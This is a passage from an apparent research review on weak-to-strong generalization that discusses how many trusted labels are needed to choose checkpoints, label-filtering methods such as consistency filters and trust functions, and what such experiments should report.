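A small set of true labels, called a trusted set, would let the developer estimate each checkpoint's accuracy. The smaller the difference the developer wants to detect, the more labels the set needs. If a checkpoint is about 80% accurate, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n questions is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 2 points with 400 labels and 0.8 points with 2,500. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 accuracy points, a 2-point error in accuracy is a 10-point error in PGR, as large as the median advantage of the oracle over weak-label stopping on language tasks.

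Comparing checkpoints on the same questions is much more precise than these figures suggest, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose only the earlier of two checkpoints is right on 4.5% of questions, and only the later one is right on 1.5%. The earlier checkpoint is then 3 points more accurate. With 400 shared questions, the standard error of this difference is about 1.2 points. If each checkpoint had its own 400 questions, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and each would need about 2,200 questions to match the precision of the paired comparison.

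On a task with two possible answers, the developer can reduce labeling further by collecting true answers only where the checkpoints disagree. Only those questions affect the comparison, and here they make up 24 of the 400. If the developer ran both checkpoints on many more unlabeled questions, 400 true answers would be enough to cover about 6,700 questions, and the standard error would fall to 0.3 points. Even the loss in reward modeling, at most about 0.6 of an accuracy point, could be twice that error.

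This saving has limits. Comparing 20 checkpoints requires an answer to every question on which any two of them differ, and the best of the 20 scores will still be biased upward. The questions on which checkpoints differ are also likely to be hard, and human experts may get some of them wrong too. If the experts make the same systematic mistakes as the supervisor, the wrong checkpoint will score highest on the trusted set.

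Li and Cai find that the number of true labels needed to tell whether training helped grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many labels. In their simulations, about 100 labels were enough to settle up to 256 comparisons at once when the comparisons were duplicates of each other. When the comparisons were independent, two required 175 labels and 256 required 749. Neighboring checkpoints make very similar predictions, so comparing many of them is probably closer to the duplicate case.

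### Training on the trusted labels instead

Anyone with a trusted set of true labels could also train on it. Zhu and colleagues found that about 30 true labels per class were usually enough to choose good settings for weakly supervised methods. But fine-tuning on only the true labels often worked better, even with as few as 10 to 20 per class. With fewer than five per class, it was better to use them for validation.

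They also tested simply fine-tuning the model on the weak labels and then on the true ones. More elaborate methods barely beat this, even with only five true labels per class and when those methods could also train on them. The stopping time for the weak labels may matter less with this approach, because the later training can correct some of the errors the model copied.

*Losses over Labels* (2022) gives somewhat more support for validation. With 10 to 100 true labels per class for choosing settings and stopping times, its weakly supervised method did about as well as or better than the other methods tested. On one dataset, from YouTube, it also beat a model trained directly on the same true labels.

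Both studies used ordinary weak supervision, with no large gap between a weak model and a strong one. A very capable student may need even fewer true labels. Burns and colleagues put five correctly labeled examples in the prompt of their largest models, without fine-tuning them. On many of the seven tasks tested, these models did about as well as models fine-tuned on the full set of true labels. An experiment that uses 400 true labels to choose a checkpoint should therefore also report how well the student does when trained on those 400 labels.

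### Filtering the labels

Other methods try to remove the errors the student would copy, without changing the length of training. In the two-direction example, suppose filtering reduced the supervisor's weight on the useless feature from 0.4 to 0.1. A fully trained student would then have an error of 0.05, the same as a student trained on the original labels and stopped at the best time, and there would be little reason to stop early.

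The consistency filter that Shi and colleagues applied to math problems raised PGR on GSM8K from 7.19% to 98.56% with Llama 3, and a second stage raised it to 120.50%. The filter runs without true labels, but choosing how strict to make it requires them. The table gives PGR after filtering alone, in percent, by how much agreement the filter required among the supervisor's ten sampled answers.

| Required agreement | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
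|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7 | 36 | 51 | 66 |
| 30% | 82 | 36 | 74 | 120 |
| 50% | 75 | 66 | 78 | 76 |
| 70% | 99 | 113 | 83 | 61 |
| 90% | 96 | 94 | 73 | 7 |

Requiring 70% agreement was best in three of the four columns, but on MATH, the harder benchmark, the DeepSeek student did worse with it than with no filter. The headline results use the setting that scored best on the test questions in each column, so they are oracle results, like those from an oracle stopping time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold varies a lot between tasks and list automatic selection as future work. Strict filters also remove the harder problems. In one case, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

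The paper's text incorrectly gives the unfiltered Llama 3 student's accuracy on MATH as 18.2%. Its tables give 27.2%, which matches the reported PGR. The supervisor scored 23.8% and the ceiling 33.2%, and (27.2 − 23.8)/(33.2 − 23.8) is 36.17%, whereas an accuracy of 18.2% would give a PGR of about −60%. Filtering therefore improved accuracy on MATH by about 7 points, rather than the 16 implied by the text.

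These experiments also don't separate label quality from training time. Every student trained for two epochs in batches of 128, so 7,000 unfiltered GSM8K problems take about 110 steps and a filtered set takes fewer. Some of the benefit of filtering could come from the shorter run. The second stage added problems back and usually raised accuracy further, which is evidence that the shorter run isn't the main explanation. Training a student on a random subset of the same size would have settled the question.

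### Trust functions and selective supervision

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a weak label is correct. They then trained students on the labels it rated most likely to be correct, and trained a comparison group on randomly chosen weak labels.

Filtering helped most for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor, averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training with random weak labels, 80.9% with trusted weak labels and 81.2% with true labels. Filtering therefore raised recovery, the share of the improvement from true labels that the student achieved with weak labels, from 12% to 96%.

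Recovery uses the untrained student's score as its baseline, while PGR uses the supervisor's, which was 43.1% here. PGR would be 0.81 before any training, 0.83 with random weak labels, and 0.99 with trusted ones. Recovery is therefore more informative when the student starts far ahead of its supervisor.

The method requires true labels from a related task, though not from the target task itself. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with known answers. The network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. On competition math, where only 69% of the labels the network kept were correct, an 8-billion-parameter student's recovery rose from 84% to 91%.

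*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead uses a classifier to estimate, for each question, whether the student already knows the answer. If the estimate is high enough, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The classifier was trained on questions with true answers from ARC, a science exam dataset. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR rose from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on the reading-comprehension dataset BoolQ, and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reasoning.

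The ARC answers may also have helped apart from their use in choosing between labels. In one control, the student learned the ARC classification task alongside the weak labels but didn't use the classifier to choose between labels. Its PGR on SciQ was 64%, about three quarters of the way from ordinary training to the full method. The classifier also doesn't work on every dataset. Its ROC AUC was 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing.

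All the students in that study trained for two epochs, so it doesn't show whether selective supervision removes a late decline or raises accuracy throughout training. Scoring checkpoints from filtered and unfiltered runs of equal length would distinguish these possibilities. If filtering removes the errors that students copy late in training, the accuracy curves should separate mainly after the unfiltered student's peak.

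### What an experiment should report

A useful report on a weak-to-strong experiment would include:

- the student's accuracy on true labels throughout training, with the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule
- the rule used to choose the reported checkpoint, which labels that rule used and how many checkpoints it compared
- the scores of the chosen, final and best checkpoints, with the best one chosen on different questions from those used to score it
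- the share of the supervisor's right and wrong answers that the student repeats at each checkpoint, which would show whether a decline comes from copying
- every other use of true labels, including tuning a filter or training a classifier on a related task

Burns and colleagues state that they checked their students against the true answers many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of these checks, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process until the end. Researchers who tune a stopping rule on some tasks could likewise test it only on tasks they didn't use to choose it.
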